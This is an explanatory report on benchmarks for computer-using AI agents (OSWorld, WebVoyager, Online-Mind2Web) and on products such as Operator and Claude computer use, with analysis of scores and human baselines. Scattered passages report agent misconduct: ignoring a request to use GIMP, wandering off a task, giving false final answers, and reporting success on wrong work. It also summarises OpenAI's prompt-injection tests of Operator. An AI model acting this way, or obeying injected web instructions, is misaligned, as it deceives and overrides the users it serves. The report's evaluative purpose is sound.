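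Each model could use its three most recent observations and actions, and had at most 15 turns and 30 minutes per task. The turn limit probably made the models fail a few of the longest tasks, but Xie and colleagues considered 15 turns enough for most tasks, and the limit can't explain scores as low as the ones they found.

### The first results

The best model, GPT-4, scored 12.24%, and people scored 72.36%. GPT-4 got this result from the accessibility tree alone, without seeing the screen. Among models given only a screenshot, the input closest to what a person has, Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored highest, at 5.80%.

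Xie and colleagues also give results for each program:

| Program | Tasks | Impossible tasks | People | GPT-4 (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 5 | 75.00% | 20.83% |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 | 61.70% | 0.00% |
| Impress (slides) | 47 | 0 | 80.85% | 6.77% |
| Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 | 73.91% | 4.35% |
| VLC (video) | 17 | 3 | 70.59% | 23.53% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 | 46.67% | 26.67% |
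| Chrome (web) | 46 | 3 | 78.26% | 26.09% |
| VS Code (programming) | 23 | 5 | 73.91% | 30.43% |
| GIMP (images) | 26 | 10 | 73.08% | 23.08% |
| Several programs | 101 | 1 | 73.27% | 2.97% |
| All | 369 | 30 | 72.36% | 12.24% |

GPT-4 did worst on office work and on tasks that used several programs. It completed none of the 47 spreadsheet tasks and three of the 101 multi-program tasks. People did about as well with several programs as with one.

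Even the low overall scores may overstate the models' ability. An agent that declared every task impossible without trying would be right on 30 of them and score 8.1%. Of the 26 combinations of model and observation type that Xie and colleagues tested, 21 scored lower. On GIMP, where 10 of the 26 tasks are impossible, giving up every time would score 38%, compared with GPT-4's 23%. Xie and colleagues noticed that Gemini Pro, when given only screenshots, tended to declare failure and so passed some impossible tasks by luck.

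### Why the models failed

The most common fault was clicking in the wrong place. Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images. The model's plan was often correct and detailed, but it could not turn a step such as "click the Colors menu" into the right screen coordinates, a skill researchers call grounding.

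In one attempt, a small error used up the whole budget. The agent had to reduce the brightness of a picture in GIMP. It opened the Colors menu correctly, but then assumed that each item was 28 pixels high and clicked where it calculated Brightness-Contrast should be, rather than reading the menu to find it. This opened the Shadows-Highlights window. The agent cancelled, adjusted its guess and got Exposure, then Color Balance, then Color Temperature. It never found the right item.

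A wrong click could also open an unrelated program or a pop-up, and the agents rarely recovered. On websites, they tried to use pages without first closing the cookie notices in front of them. They also lacked knowledge of particular programs. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for instance, mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C, and treated double-clicking a file as a way to select it rather than open it.

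The agents failed more often when the screen layout changed. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did fairly well, succeeding 50.79% of the time, and moved the window, shrank it, or filled the screen with other programs. The success rate fell to between 15.04% and 36.5%, depending on the change. A well-written office script finds a button by its name, so it would have handled a moved window better than these agents did.

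They were much better at tasks they could finish by typing commands in a terminal. When asked to extract the subtitles from a video and save them as a file, GPT-4V did it with two commands. It also used the terminal to force-quit a frozen program, a task many people find harder than formatting a slide. But this habit could lead it to ignore what the user wanted. When told to use GIMP to cut a section out of a video, it used a terminal command instead.

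OSWorld lets agents use terminal commands and scripts instead of clicking, so a high score does not only measure skill with windows and buttons. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, and can replace much of the clicking with commands and scripts in another 30%.

### Who the human testers were

The human score now matters more than the models' first results, because later claims that agents use computers better than people depend on it. For example, *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) compares it with the scores above 85% that leading agents had reached on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026. XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, released this repaired version of the benchmark in July 2025.

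The testers were college students majoring in computer science who had basic computer skills but had never used the programs or seen the tasks. They attempted every task, and Xie and colleagues recorded how long each one took and whether the result was correct. The success rates for the individual programs correspond to 267 successes in 369 tasks, which suggests one scored attempt per task. The median time was 112 seconds, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Xie and colleagues do not give the number of testers or mention a time limit.

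The 72.36% is therefore the score of technically able beginners on their first try. Xie and colleagues did not test daily users of LibreOffice and Thunderbird, who would probably do better, particularly on the email tasks, where the students succeeded in only seven out of 15. They also did not test average office workers new to the programs, who might do worse because computer science students are more comfortable with a terminal and with settings files.

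It is also unclear why the students failed the other 102 tasks. Xie and colleagues analyze the models' failures at length but not the people's. Epoch AI assumes the causes were a mixture of ambiguous instructions, faulty tasks, and students who weren't motivated enough to persist with difficult tasks. The team was still repairing faulty tasks during the human tests. If many of the 102 failures were due to bad tasks, an agent could beat the human score on a repaired version without being any better than the students.

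Xie and colleagues describe human performance as consistent across types of task, within five percentage points. This holds for their five broad groups, but the results for individual programs range from 46.67% to 80.85%. The students also did much worse on tasks that took longer, succeeding in 84.91% of those that took up to a minute and 49.57% of those that took more than three minutes. Xie and colleagues call this 35-point drop a slight decline, which is hard to accept. The tasks are grouped by how long people took, so the slowest group may include simple tasks on which a student got stuck.

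Human scores on the same benchmark can differ between studies. Xie and colleagues also gave testers 100 tasks from WebArena and recorded a success rate of about 88%, with a median time of 35 seconds. Zhou and colleagues had measured 78.24%. If both groups had been equally good and their tasks equally hard, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. Different testers or an easier selection of tasks are more likely explanations. A similar uncertainty of several points in OSWorld's human score would not have mattered in 2024, when the best model was 60 points behind, but it would matter a good deal when comparing people with an agent that scores 75%.

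### Windows and Android

Most people don't use Linux, so an OSWorld score doesn't show how an agent would do on an ordinary office computer. Xie and colleagues adapted 43 of their tasks to Windows and tested GPT-4V on both versions, using only screenshots. It scored 4.88% on Ubuntu and 2.55% on Windows, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.7. They concluded that methods developed on OSWorld should carry over to Windows reliably. But with 43 tasks, these scores amount to about two successes on Ubuntu and one on Windows, far too few to support that conclusion.

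*Windows Agent Arena* (2024) extended OSWorld's framework to a real Windows system, with tasks across a range of programs and websites. AndroidWorld, also from 2024, tested agents on a real mobile operating system, as OSWorld had done on desktop systems. With these benchmarks, researchers could check whether an agent worked on more than one system. *Agent S* (2024), for example, tested its agent on OSWorld's 369 tasks and then on all 154 in Windows Agent Arena.

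## October 2024 to mid-2025: general models begin to operate computers

When Xie and colleagues first ran OSWorld in April 2024, models that worked only from screenshots each completed less than 6% of the tasks. By January 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released models trained to operate computers, and OpenAI's could book a restaurant table on an ordinary website.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave developers a test version of a feature called computer use. Until then, developers had mostly built a special tool for each job they gave a language model. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes the new aim as teaching the model general skills so that it could use software designed for people.

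Claude received screenshots and replied with mouse and keyboard commands. GPT-4V's most common fault on OSWorld had been clicking in the wrong place. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, training Claude to count the pixels to its target accurately was critical. Claude still had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between screenshots.

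Anthropic trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training for safety. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Google, by contrast, had kept retraining Duplex on the Web to handle the layout of each site it served. Anthropic did not say how much of this training the model needed, or how much its earlier training on text and images contributed.

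Anthropic offered Claude as a model for developers to build on, so developers had to decide when a person should step in. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* advised them to run Claude on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and websites, and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. Anthropic had seen some of the risks itself while recording demonstrations for the launch. In one session, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another, it left a programming task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

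### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, for customers in the United States who paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. A customer typed a request and could watch the agent carry it out in a browser running on OpenAI's computers. Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing Operator* that the agent closely resembled Anthropic's demonstration from October 2024.

The model behind it, Computer-Using Agent (CUA), was a version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), it worked from the pixels on the screen and used a virtual mouse and keyboard to click, scroll and type. Before each action, it reasoned in words about the current screenshot and the earlier ones.

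OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on the product, describes two kinds of training. Supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples, taught CUA to read a screen and click accurately. Reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning and its ability to correct mistakes and cope with surprises. The data included public datasets, material from the web, and recordings of human trainers completing tasks on a computer, but OpenAI did not publish the amount. Shi and colleagues had used the same two methods on toy web pages in 2017, but OpenAI started with a model that could already read, reason and interpret pictures.

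OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) sets out when the agent was supposed to involve the user:

- It asked the user to take over the browser to enter passwords or payment details, or to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors.
- It asked for approval before a significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email.
- On sensitive sites, such as email, it paused if the user stopped watching.
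- It declined some tasks altogether, such as bank transfers and decisions on job applications.

OpenAI had good reason for these rules. When it ran the model without safeguards on 100 everyday requests, the model made 13 harmful errors. The user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and an incorrect food order.

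OpenAI estimated that asking for approval cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, the finished model asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. But approval helps only if the user notices the error, and a user glancing at a reminder can miss a wrong date.

### The scores and the step budgets

Anthropic's launch announcement gave computer-use scores only for OSWorld. OpenAI reported OSWorld, WebArena and WebVoyager, a test on live websites.

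| Benchmark | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps | CUA, up to 200 steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 14.9% | 22.0% | 38.1% | 72.4% |
| WebArena | not given | not given | 58.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | not given | not given | 87.0% | not given |

The two models' OSWorld scores aren't directly comparable, because CUA's step limit was four times the higher of Claude's two limits. OpenAI found that CUA's score rose when the model was allowed more steps, so some of the 16-point difference probably comes from the higher limit.

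Claude's score rose from 14.9% to 22.0% when it was allowed more steps, but Anthropic improved the instructions at the same time, so the extra steps may not account for the whole gain. Most of the gain came from tasks in office and professional software. On tasks that used several programs, Claude's score rose only from 7.9% to 10.9%, or from 8 to 11 of the 101 tasks.

OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) describes the help CUA received. On WebArena, OpenAI gave it tips for each website, such as which menu held the online store's sales reports, and told it how to format answers. On OSWorld, OpenAI moved the bar of program icons to the other side of the screen, which helped slightly. It also told CUA that it had full authority to act and that nobody would be watching, so it shouldn't ask for confirmation. This instruction makes sense in a test with no user present, but it means the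 38.1% score is for an agent working alone, whereas Operator's customers received one that stopped for approval.

CUA's advantage was largest over other agents that used only a screen, mouse and keyboard, the best of which had previously scored 36.2% on WebArena. Agents built specially for the web had already reached 57.1% on WebArena and 87.0% on WebVoyager, the latter the same score as CUA. OpenAI matched these specialized agents with a method that also worked on a desktop.

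### Booking the restaurant table through the screen

Operator's launch featured errands much like those Siri's makers had demonstrated in 2010. Information Age reported that OpenAI showed it reserving restaurant tables, buying clothes and ordering food. In the livestream, a user uploaded a photo of a handwritten grocery list and asked Operator to buy everything on it through Instacart, a delivery service, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025). The product's suggested requests included finding a restaurant with a good happy hour for six people. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that people could already do all the demonstrated tasks easily without AI.

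The method, however, was different. Suppose that on Monday, February 3, 2025, a customer asks Operator to book a table for four at the Harbor Grill at seven on Friday. The attempt might go like this:

| What the screenshot shows | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| An empty browser page | Types "Harbor Grill reservations" and presses Enter |
| Search results | Clicks the restaurant's own website |
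| The home page, partly hidden by a cookie notice | Clicks "Reject all" |
| The whole home page | Clicks "Book a table" |
| A form set to two people | Opens the menu for party size |
| A list of numbers | Clicks 4 |
| The form, now set to four people | Opens the calendar |
| The month of February | Clicks Friday the 7th |
| Free tables at 6:15, 7:00 and 8:30 | Clicks 7:00 |
| Boxes for a name and phone number | Types the customer's details |
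| A summary of the booking | Asks the customer to approve it |
| The same summary, after the customer agrees | Clicks "Confirm" |
| A confirmation page | Tells the customer that the table is booked |

The Alexa skill did this with one command to a booking service, but only after a developer had written the intent, defined its slots and connected the service. Operator needs none of this preparation. It finds the party-size menu by reading the page, and it can read the new form if the restaurant redesigns it.

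Operator did not require a custom connection to a company's services, but OpenAI still sought business partners and said it was working with OpenTable, Instacart, Uber and others. An agent that works through the screen needs a website to use, and the site's owner can block automated visitors. If the Harbor Grill took reservations only by phone, Operator could not have booked a table, though Duplex might have.

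The bigger change is that the same agent can handle the request the Alexa skill could not: "Move it if my flight is late, and tell the others." On Friday afternoon, the agent can open the airline's website, enter the flight number and read that the plane will land 50 minutes late. It can return to the restaurant's page, click "Change booking" and choose 8:30. Then it can find the three friends' addresses in the customer's email and draft a message. The customer has to supply the flight number and the friends' names, or explain where to find them, but no developer has to anticipate this combination of tasks. If the booking depended on a sick babysitter instead, the agent would read a text or an email rather than the airline's page.

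Operator would have needed a lot of attention from the customer, who would have had to log in to the email account and approve both the new booking and the message. It would also have paused whenever the customer stopped watching the inbox, which would be difficult to avoid on a plane. OpenAI's announcement didn't describe a way to leave Operator waiting for a delay, so the customer would have had to make the request on Friday.

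Each extra website also adds a chance of failure. If an agent had an 80% chance of completing each of the airline, restaurant and email parts, and failures were independent, it would complete all three about half the time.

### Slower, costlier and wrong in new ways

An agent is slower than a booking service, which normally answers a command almost at once, because the agent must process a new screenshot before every click. In a 2025 test, Operator used 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and it took up to 44 minutes on some hard tasks. Sherwood News judged that supervising Operator would probably take longer than doing the job oneself.

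Each screenshot also costs money to process. The best indication of the price comes from later tests at Princeton University, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted 300 tasks on live websites using a simple web agent called SeeAct. The results page, *SeeAct*, lists a total cost of $171.07, or about 57 cents per task. The true cost may be lower because, according to a notice on the university's *Online Mind2Web* page, some of its reported costs count the same response twice. Even so, a restaurant chain handling thousands of bookings a day would have good reason to keep using an API.

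An agent can also misread a calendar, book the wrong Friday and report success, whereas a booking API can return an error if it receives an impossible date. Operator was particularly poor at copying random-looking text. OpenAI asked it ten times to find a virus's genetic sequence on a website and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page every time but never copied the letters correctly. It usually read such text from the screen and retyped it instead of copying and pasting, which risked errors in text such as an airline booking code.

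Small changes in the wording of a request could greatly affect whether Operator succeeded. OpenAI asked it to find a London concert hall for 150 people on a website that lists venues. Operator succeeded in eight of ten attempts when the request gave exact hours and suggested checking the site's filters, but in three of ten when the hours were less precise and the request didn't mention the filters.

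Websites and emails can also contain instructions meant to mislead an agent, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 such attacks, all of which had worked on earlier versions. The final model was susceptible to 23% of them, compared with 62% for a model without protections. A separate program that OpenAI added to detect suspicious content caught 99% of 77 attacks in another test. A slot-filling assistant gave attackers much less opportunity because it did not read web pages and decide what to do next.

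### WebVoyager and its easy tasks

CUA's 87% on WebVoyager suggested that web errands were nearly a solved problem. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) had introduced both an agent and a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Maps. The researchers adapted some tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier collection, had GPT-4 generate more, and left out websites that required a login or a CAPTCHA. Their agent scored 59.1% with a limit of 15 steps.

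Live websites change, so only 22.3% of the tasks had a stable list of correct answers. He and colleagues relied mainly on people to judge the attempts, but also used GPT-4V to judge them from the agent's answer and screenshots. With all the screenshots from an attempt, GPT-4V's verdicts matched those of the human judges 85.3% of the time.

OpenAI used a similar automatic judge and removed 35 tasks that no longer worked. Removing them can't explain much of CUA's high score, because it would still have scored about 82% on the full set even if it had failed all 35.

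### Online-Mind2Web

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, suspected that WebVoyager's tasks were too easy. They built a simple agent that only searched Google, clicked on one of the results and looked for the answer there. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. In one, the agent has to find used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012 and sort them by price, and in another it has to make a picture of a frog with the caption "Enjoy your life". Xue and colleagues took most of the tasks from earlier collections and wrote 75 new ones. They had to check the old ones because 47% of a sample of 650 Mind2Web tasks were invalid or had outdated solutions. They also left out websites with strong bot protection.

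The benchmark has 83 easy tasks, which a person needed up to five steps to complete, 143 medium tasks of six to ten steps, and 74 hard tasks of 11 or more. The simple search agent completed only 22% of a sample of 100 tasks.

Xue and colleagues tested six agents. They started each attempt on the relevant website and told the agent not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt from its screenshots and list of actions, and a third settled disagreements. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, 26 percentage points below its WebVoyager score. Browser Use, an open-source agent whose makers had reported 89% on WebVoyager, completed 30.0%.

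Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's newer model, scored 56.3%, close enough to Operator's score that the difference could be chance. The other three agents, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 28% and 31%. One of them was SeeAct, released in early 2024, so a year of new web agents had produced little improvement outside Anthropic and OpenAI.

Harder tasks and the ban on searching Google account for some of the drop from WebVoyager, but the judging probably accounts for more. WebVoyager's automatic judge reads the agent's final answer, which often contained false claims. Browser Use, for example, listed cars "near Kentwood", Michigan, that were in Wisconsin and California. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply WebVoyager's judging method to the new attempts, and its verdicts matched human judgments only 73.9% of the time.

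The step limits also differed. Browser Use, SeeAct and another open-source agent, Agent-E, had 25 steps, and Claude 3.7 had 50, with its extended reasoning switched off to save money. These limits may have lowered their scores, though most of the tasks took people ten steps or fewer.

Mistakes with filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors. When asked for Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012, for example, it set the filter to 2001 to 2012. WebJudge, Xue and colleagues' automatic judge, fails an agent that sets a price range of $0 to $200 when the user wanted $25 to $200, though many shoppers would accept a few extra cheap items. If the human judges were as strict, Operator's 61.3% success rate somewhat understates how often it would have satisfied a user.

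WebJudge lists the requirements of the task, selects the screenshots relevant to them, and decides whether the attempt succeeded. It does not use the agent's own report of what it did. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, its verdicts matched human judgments 85.7% of the time. But its errors affected some agents more than others, and it scored Claude 3.7 nine points lower than people did.

### Results since 2025

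Xue and colleagues were right to be pessimistic in April 2025, but agents have since improved substantially. OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one built on its reasoning model, o3, and in July 2025 made Operator part of ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web using only screenshots. The agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser had scored 70.9%.

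OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it judged the attempts, and the choice of judge can change a score considerably. *Online-Mind2Web*, Steel.dev's list of published results, shows an agent called Navigator at 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge. But even with 14 points subtracted, GPT-5.4's score would be well above Operator's 61.3%.

Results with human judges also support the improvement. By July 2026, two newer agents had scored above 97% on Online-Mind2Web, according to Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*. One of them, Hark's Handoff, completed every hard task. The best agents now fail too few tasks for their scores to show which is best.

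Some of the remaining failures may be due to blocked websites or outdated tasks rather than the agents. In October 2026, *Back to Basics* reported removing 20 Online-Mind2Web tasks because the websites blocked the testers' network. It also cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536, removing tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from that network. The same agent scored 60.3% on the full WebVoyager set and 69.2% on the reduced one.

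## July 2025 to August 2026: OSWorld is repaired and models pass its human score

Outdated tasks and blocked websites affected OSWorld too, although most of its tasks run on a desktop the testers control. By mid-2025, some tasks were impossible to complete, and agents were being marked as failing others that they had completed. On July 28, 2025, XLANG Lab released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. Over the next year, the best scores on it rose from about 60% to 90%, passing the 72.36% that people had scored on the original test.

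### More than 300 reported faults

According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months on the repairs and dealt with more than 300 reported faults. The team had already spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release, and hundreds more on maintenance afterwards.

Many of the reports came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Simular. These companies had good reason to study the tasks their agents failed and report checkers that rejected correct work, but less reason to report checkers that accepted incorrect work. The repairs therefore probably raised scores more often than they lowered them.

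Some faults came from changes to websites. Speedtest.net had removed the results-export button that one task relied on. A car-rental site had added a CAPTCHA, and other sites blocked the testers' computers or visitors from certain countries. XLANG Lab replaced some sites with similar ones and rewrote checkers to look at a page's address instead of its layout. It also marked the tasks most likely to break again.

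Some instructions were also ambiguous. One task required a green background but didn't specify the shade. Another required joining two tables but didn't explain what to do with the second table's header row. A third required double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and an agent could reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone. In many such cases, the team kept the wording and made the checker accept every sensible result.

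Some checkers had been too strict from the start. They failed spreadsheets over details such as a missing dollar sign, or rejected a formula that gave the right answer in a different way. OSWorld had labeled one task impossible because the code editor VS Code has no built-in setting for the background the user wanted. The checker would fail an agent that set the background by installing an extension.

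The least obvious faults involved timing. In one task, the agent had to insert a picture at the cursor. The test software first opened a document and pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor was still loading, the key presses had no effect, and the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place. A team with faster computers could therefore get a higher score with the same agent. The repaired software waits for the program to open. It also runs up to 50 virtual machines at once on rented Amazon servers, which cuts the time for a full test from more than ten hours to less than one.

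XLANG Lab wrote that it mostly changed the checkers, and reworded instructions only when necessary. But Epoch AI found that the July release had changed most of the instructions, and that the team had since changed about another 10% of them. Clearer instructions make a better test, but two agents tested six months apart may have taken slightly different versions of it.

The repaired tasks replaced the originals in the same place online, so anyone who downloaded OSWorld after July 2025 got the new version, and many people still called it OSWorld. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in early 2026, it put scores from both versions on one chart, with a note explaining that scores before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from the original test and later ones from the repaired test. Part of the rise on that chart may therefore come from the repairs.

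### Official results and companies' own

XLANG Lab also began to run agents itself. Until then, each team had tested its own agent on its own copy of OSWorld, and according to XLANG Lab, some had modified tasks to get higher scores. For an official result, developers submit their agent's code, which XLANG Lab runs on its own servers and may publish. Developers can keep the underlying model private. An institution that XLANG Lab trusts may instead send records of a test it ran itself, so not every official result comes from an independent run.

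A company that tests its own model chooses the harness, the step budget and the number of attempts, but its score isn't always higher than the official one. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the official result was 62.9%. For Sonnet 4.6, VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figure as 72.5%, against 72.1% in the official list. OpenAI reported 38.1% for CUA, whose best official result was 31.3%. But OpenAI had used the original tasks and allowed up to 200 steps, twice the official maximum for that model.

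Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results up to August 7, 2026, shows how strongly the step budget affects some agents:

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenAI's CUA | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

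CoACT-1, from Salesforce and two American universities, led the first official ranking. Every agent here gained at least five points when its budget rose from 15 steps to 50, and Sonnet 4.5 gained 15 points. Raising the budget from 50 steps to 100 helped less. Sonnet 4's small drop is probably due to chance, because most of these results come from a single run. Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with 15 steps than its predecessor did with 50.

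### Tasks that barely need a screen

After the repairs, two reviewers at Epoch AI looked at what the benchmark measured. One examined all 361 tasks that don't use Google Drive, and the other checked a random sample. Their estimates, some of which came up earlier in connection with the original test, work out as follows:

| Finding | Share | Tasks, out of 361 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can finish using only a terminal | 15% | about 54 |
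| Commands and scripts can replace much of the clicking | a further 30% | about 108 |
| The task depends on live data from the internet | 10% | about 36 |
| The task has a serious error | 10% | about 36 |

The last two rows can overlap with the others. Going by the first two, almost half the test needs little or no work in windows and menus. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would click and drag, but an agent can find out which file is open and change it with a few lines of Python.

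Agents with a tool for running code scored considerably higher on the official list than agents that only clicked and typed. But leaving out the tool didn't fully separate coding from clicking and typing, because an agent could still use code without it. In one run that Epoch AI found, Claude Sonnet 4 had no such tool but installed two spreadsheet packages and used them to build a table of contacts.

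An agent that scores well by editing spreadsheet files with scripts may be no help with an old accounting system that can only be used through its graphical interface.

Some tasks mainly test whether an agent can guess what the user meant, which is a useful skill in an assistant but a different one from operating the software. In one, the agent must align the first text box on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or moving its text, and on two of the slides involved the box belongs to a group. One reviewer thought the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer. In general, the reviewer who knew more about how people format slides, images or code was less bothered by the wording.

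The serious errors could make a checker reject correct work or accept bad work. In one task the agent calculates a price from a table, and the stored answer was 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers couldn't identify. Other checkers, like the one that accepts any reduction in zoom, pass work that no user would want. A one-point difference between two agents is about four tasks, so a few such errors can change which one ranks higher.

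### GPT-5.4's 75%

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". OpenAI's earlier general model, GPT-5.2, had scored 47.3%, but a change in screenshot settings complicates the comparison. According to a note under OpenAI's main results table, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released between the two, first scored 64.7%, then 74.0% when OpenAI retested it with a new setting that kept screenshots at their original resolution.

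| Model | Screenshots | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | not stated | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, first report | reduced | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, second report | original size | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | not stated | 75.0% |
| People (2024, original test) | | 72.4% |

The new setting raised the score by 9.3 points, or about 34 tasks, with no change to the model. If the software halves a screenshot's width and height before the model receives it, a toolbar icon 16 pixels wide shrinks to eight, small labels blur, and an error of one pixel in the model's aim becomes two pixels on the real screen. OpenAI said that developers who tried the larger images saw strong gains in click accuracy.

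The same setting probably explains a good part of the rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Of the 27.7-point gain, 17.4 points separate GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.3-Codex as first reported, 9.3 came from the larger screenshots, and 1.0 separates GPT-5.3-Codex from GPT-5.4 in the final figures. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 with reduced images, about a third of the gain may have come from the change in screenshot size. GPT-5.2 might have scored well above 47.3% with the new setting.

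OpenAI's results on web tasks fit this explanation. On WebArena-Verified, a repaired version of WebArena, GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 65.4%. GPT-5.4 could read both the page's DOM and screenshots on this test, so it depended less on seeing small details. But the two tests differ in many other ways, so this two-point gain doesn't prove what caused the 28-point gain on the other test.

The improvement is real for customers who use the new setting. But it is an improvement to the whole system, so the 64.7% and 74.0% scores would be a misleading measure of how much a model had learned.

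OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning level in a research environment, which it said might behave slightly differently from ChatGPT. It did not state the step budget or the number of runs behind the 75.0% score. The model also has no entry in Yutori's copy of the official results, so the score depends on OpenAI's own test.

### Who passed the human score first

OpenAI did not claim that GPT-5.4 was the first AI system to beat the human score, and it was not. At least three others had done so in the previous three months:

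| Date | System | Score | Lead over people | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Simular's Agent S | 72.6% | 1 task | best of 10 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | 1 task | average of 5 runs |
| February 2026 | Lenovo's HIPPO | 74.5% | 8 tasks | 1 run |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 10 tasks | not stated |

Simular (2025) claimed that its Agent S was the first to pass the human score on OSWorld, and its chief executive called the result "a historic moment". Agent S attempted each task ten times and selected the best attempt. The people in the 2024 study apparently had only one scored attempt at each task, so the two scores were not directly comparable. With one attempt per task, the same agent averaged 66.0% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, six points below people. Repeated attempts are easy in a virtual machine but much harder on somebody's own computer, where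 ten attempts at sending an email might send ten emails.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a better claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, gives 72.7% as the average of five runs, counting only first attempts, with a screen 1080 pixels high and a limit of 100 steps. heise online's *GPT-5.4*, a news report on OpenAI's release, listed this score beside GPT-5.4's and the human figure, so the order of events was clear at the time. But Opus 4.6 beat the human figure by about one task in 369. HIPPO's lead was larger and official, though HIPPO is a harness built around Opus 4.5 with a tool for running code, rather than a new model.

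Anthropic was more cautious, writing that Sonnet 4.6, which came within a point of the human score on OSWorld-Verified, "certainly still lags behind the most skilled humans at using computers". This is consistent with the result, since the students who set the human score were new to the programs.

### How much a lead of ten tasks is worth

People completed 267 of the 369 tasks. A score of 75.0% is about 277, which gives GPT-5.4 a lead of ten.

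If the authors of OSWorld had happened to write a different 369 tasks of the same kind, both scores would have come out a little differently. The standard error measures how much. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For GPT-5.4 this is √(0.750 × 0.250 / 369) = 0.0225, and for people √(0.7236 × 0.2764 / 369) = 0.0233. Each score is therefore uncertain by about 2.3 percentage points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

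√(2.25² + 2.33²) = 3.2 points

GPT-5.4's lead of 2.6 points is smaller than that. If the model and the students were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 40% of the time. The data are consistent with anything from a 4-point deficit to a 9-point lead for the model.

This calculation is a little harsh, because the model and the students attempted mostly the same tasks. A fairer method is to count only the tasks on which one succeeded and the other failed. If GPT-5.4 alone completed 15 tasks and the students alone completed five, that would be fairly good evidence that the model was better. If the split was 40 to 30, the lead would still be ten tasks, but luck could easily explain it. OpenAI's announcement gave no task-by-task results, so readers couldn't tell which case applied.

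Agents' scores also vary between runs on identical tasks. In the official results, ten runs of Agent S with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, or between five and six tasks. Averaging five runs, as Anthropic did, removes more than half of this variation but does not reduce the uncertainty in the human score.

The gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is about eight times its standard error, so chance can't explain it, however much of it came from larger screenshots. The 9.3-point effect of screenshot resolution is also larger than chance would normally produce.

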